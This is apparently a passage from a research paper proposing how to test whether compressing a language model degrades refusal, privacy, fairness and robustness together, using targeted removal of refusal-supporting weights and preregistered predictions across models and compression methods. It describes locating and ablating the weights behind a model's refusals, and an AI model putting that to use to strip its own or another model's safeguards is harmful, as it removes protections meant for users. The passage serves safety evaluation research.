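Bates and colleagues conclude that no statistical definition of a dissociation is right in itself, and that outside evidence is needed to show which dissociations are real. For compression, the best outside evidence would be a successful prediction from a targeted lesion.

The researchers would start with one uncompressed model. They would use half of their prompts to find the weights that support refusal, then remove those weights and measure all four capacities on the other half. They would do the same for fairness, privacy and robustness where they can find suitable weights. Suppose that removing the refusal weights lowers refusal by 50 points and the protection of private details in a prompt by 30, but leaves fairness unchanged. They would then predict that compression that damages those weights will harm both refusal and this kind of privacy, but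 not fairness.

Next, the researchers would make compressed copies of the model and measure how much compression distorts the output of the refusal weights in each copy. They would use these measurements to predict which copies will lose the most refusal and the most privacy, and publish the predictions before running any behavioural tests. The predictions have to do better than simpler ones based on perplexity, total error, or how narrowly the original model refused. Otherwise, general damage explains the results just as well.

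The researchers should then test the prediction on compression methods that weren't used to develop it. If it works for quantization but fails for pruning and low-rank factorization, it probably describes something specific to quantization. Next, they should test it on new models, ideally from other developers. The important weights will differ between models, so the researchers would repeat the whole procedure with the same settings and check whether the same capacities decline together. A pattern found only in the first model could still be real, but it would be specific to that model and perhaps its training data.

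One correct prediction about whether two capacities decline together would be weak evidence, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Four capacities form six pairs, and guessing would get all six right only once in 64 attempts if the pairs were independent. They aren't entirely independent, so guessing would succeed somewhat more often, but luck would be an unlikely explanation if all six predictions also held in two or three new models.
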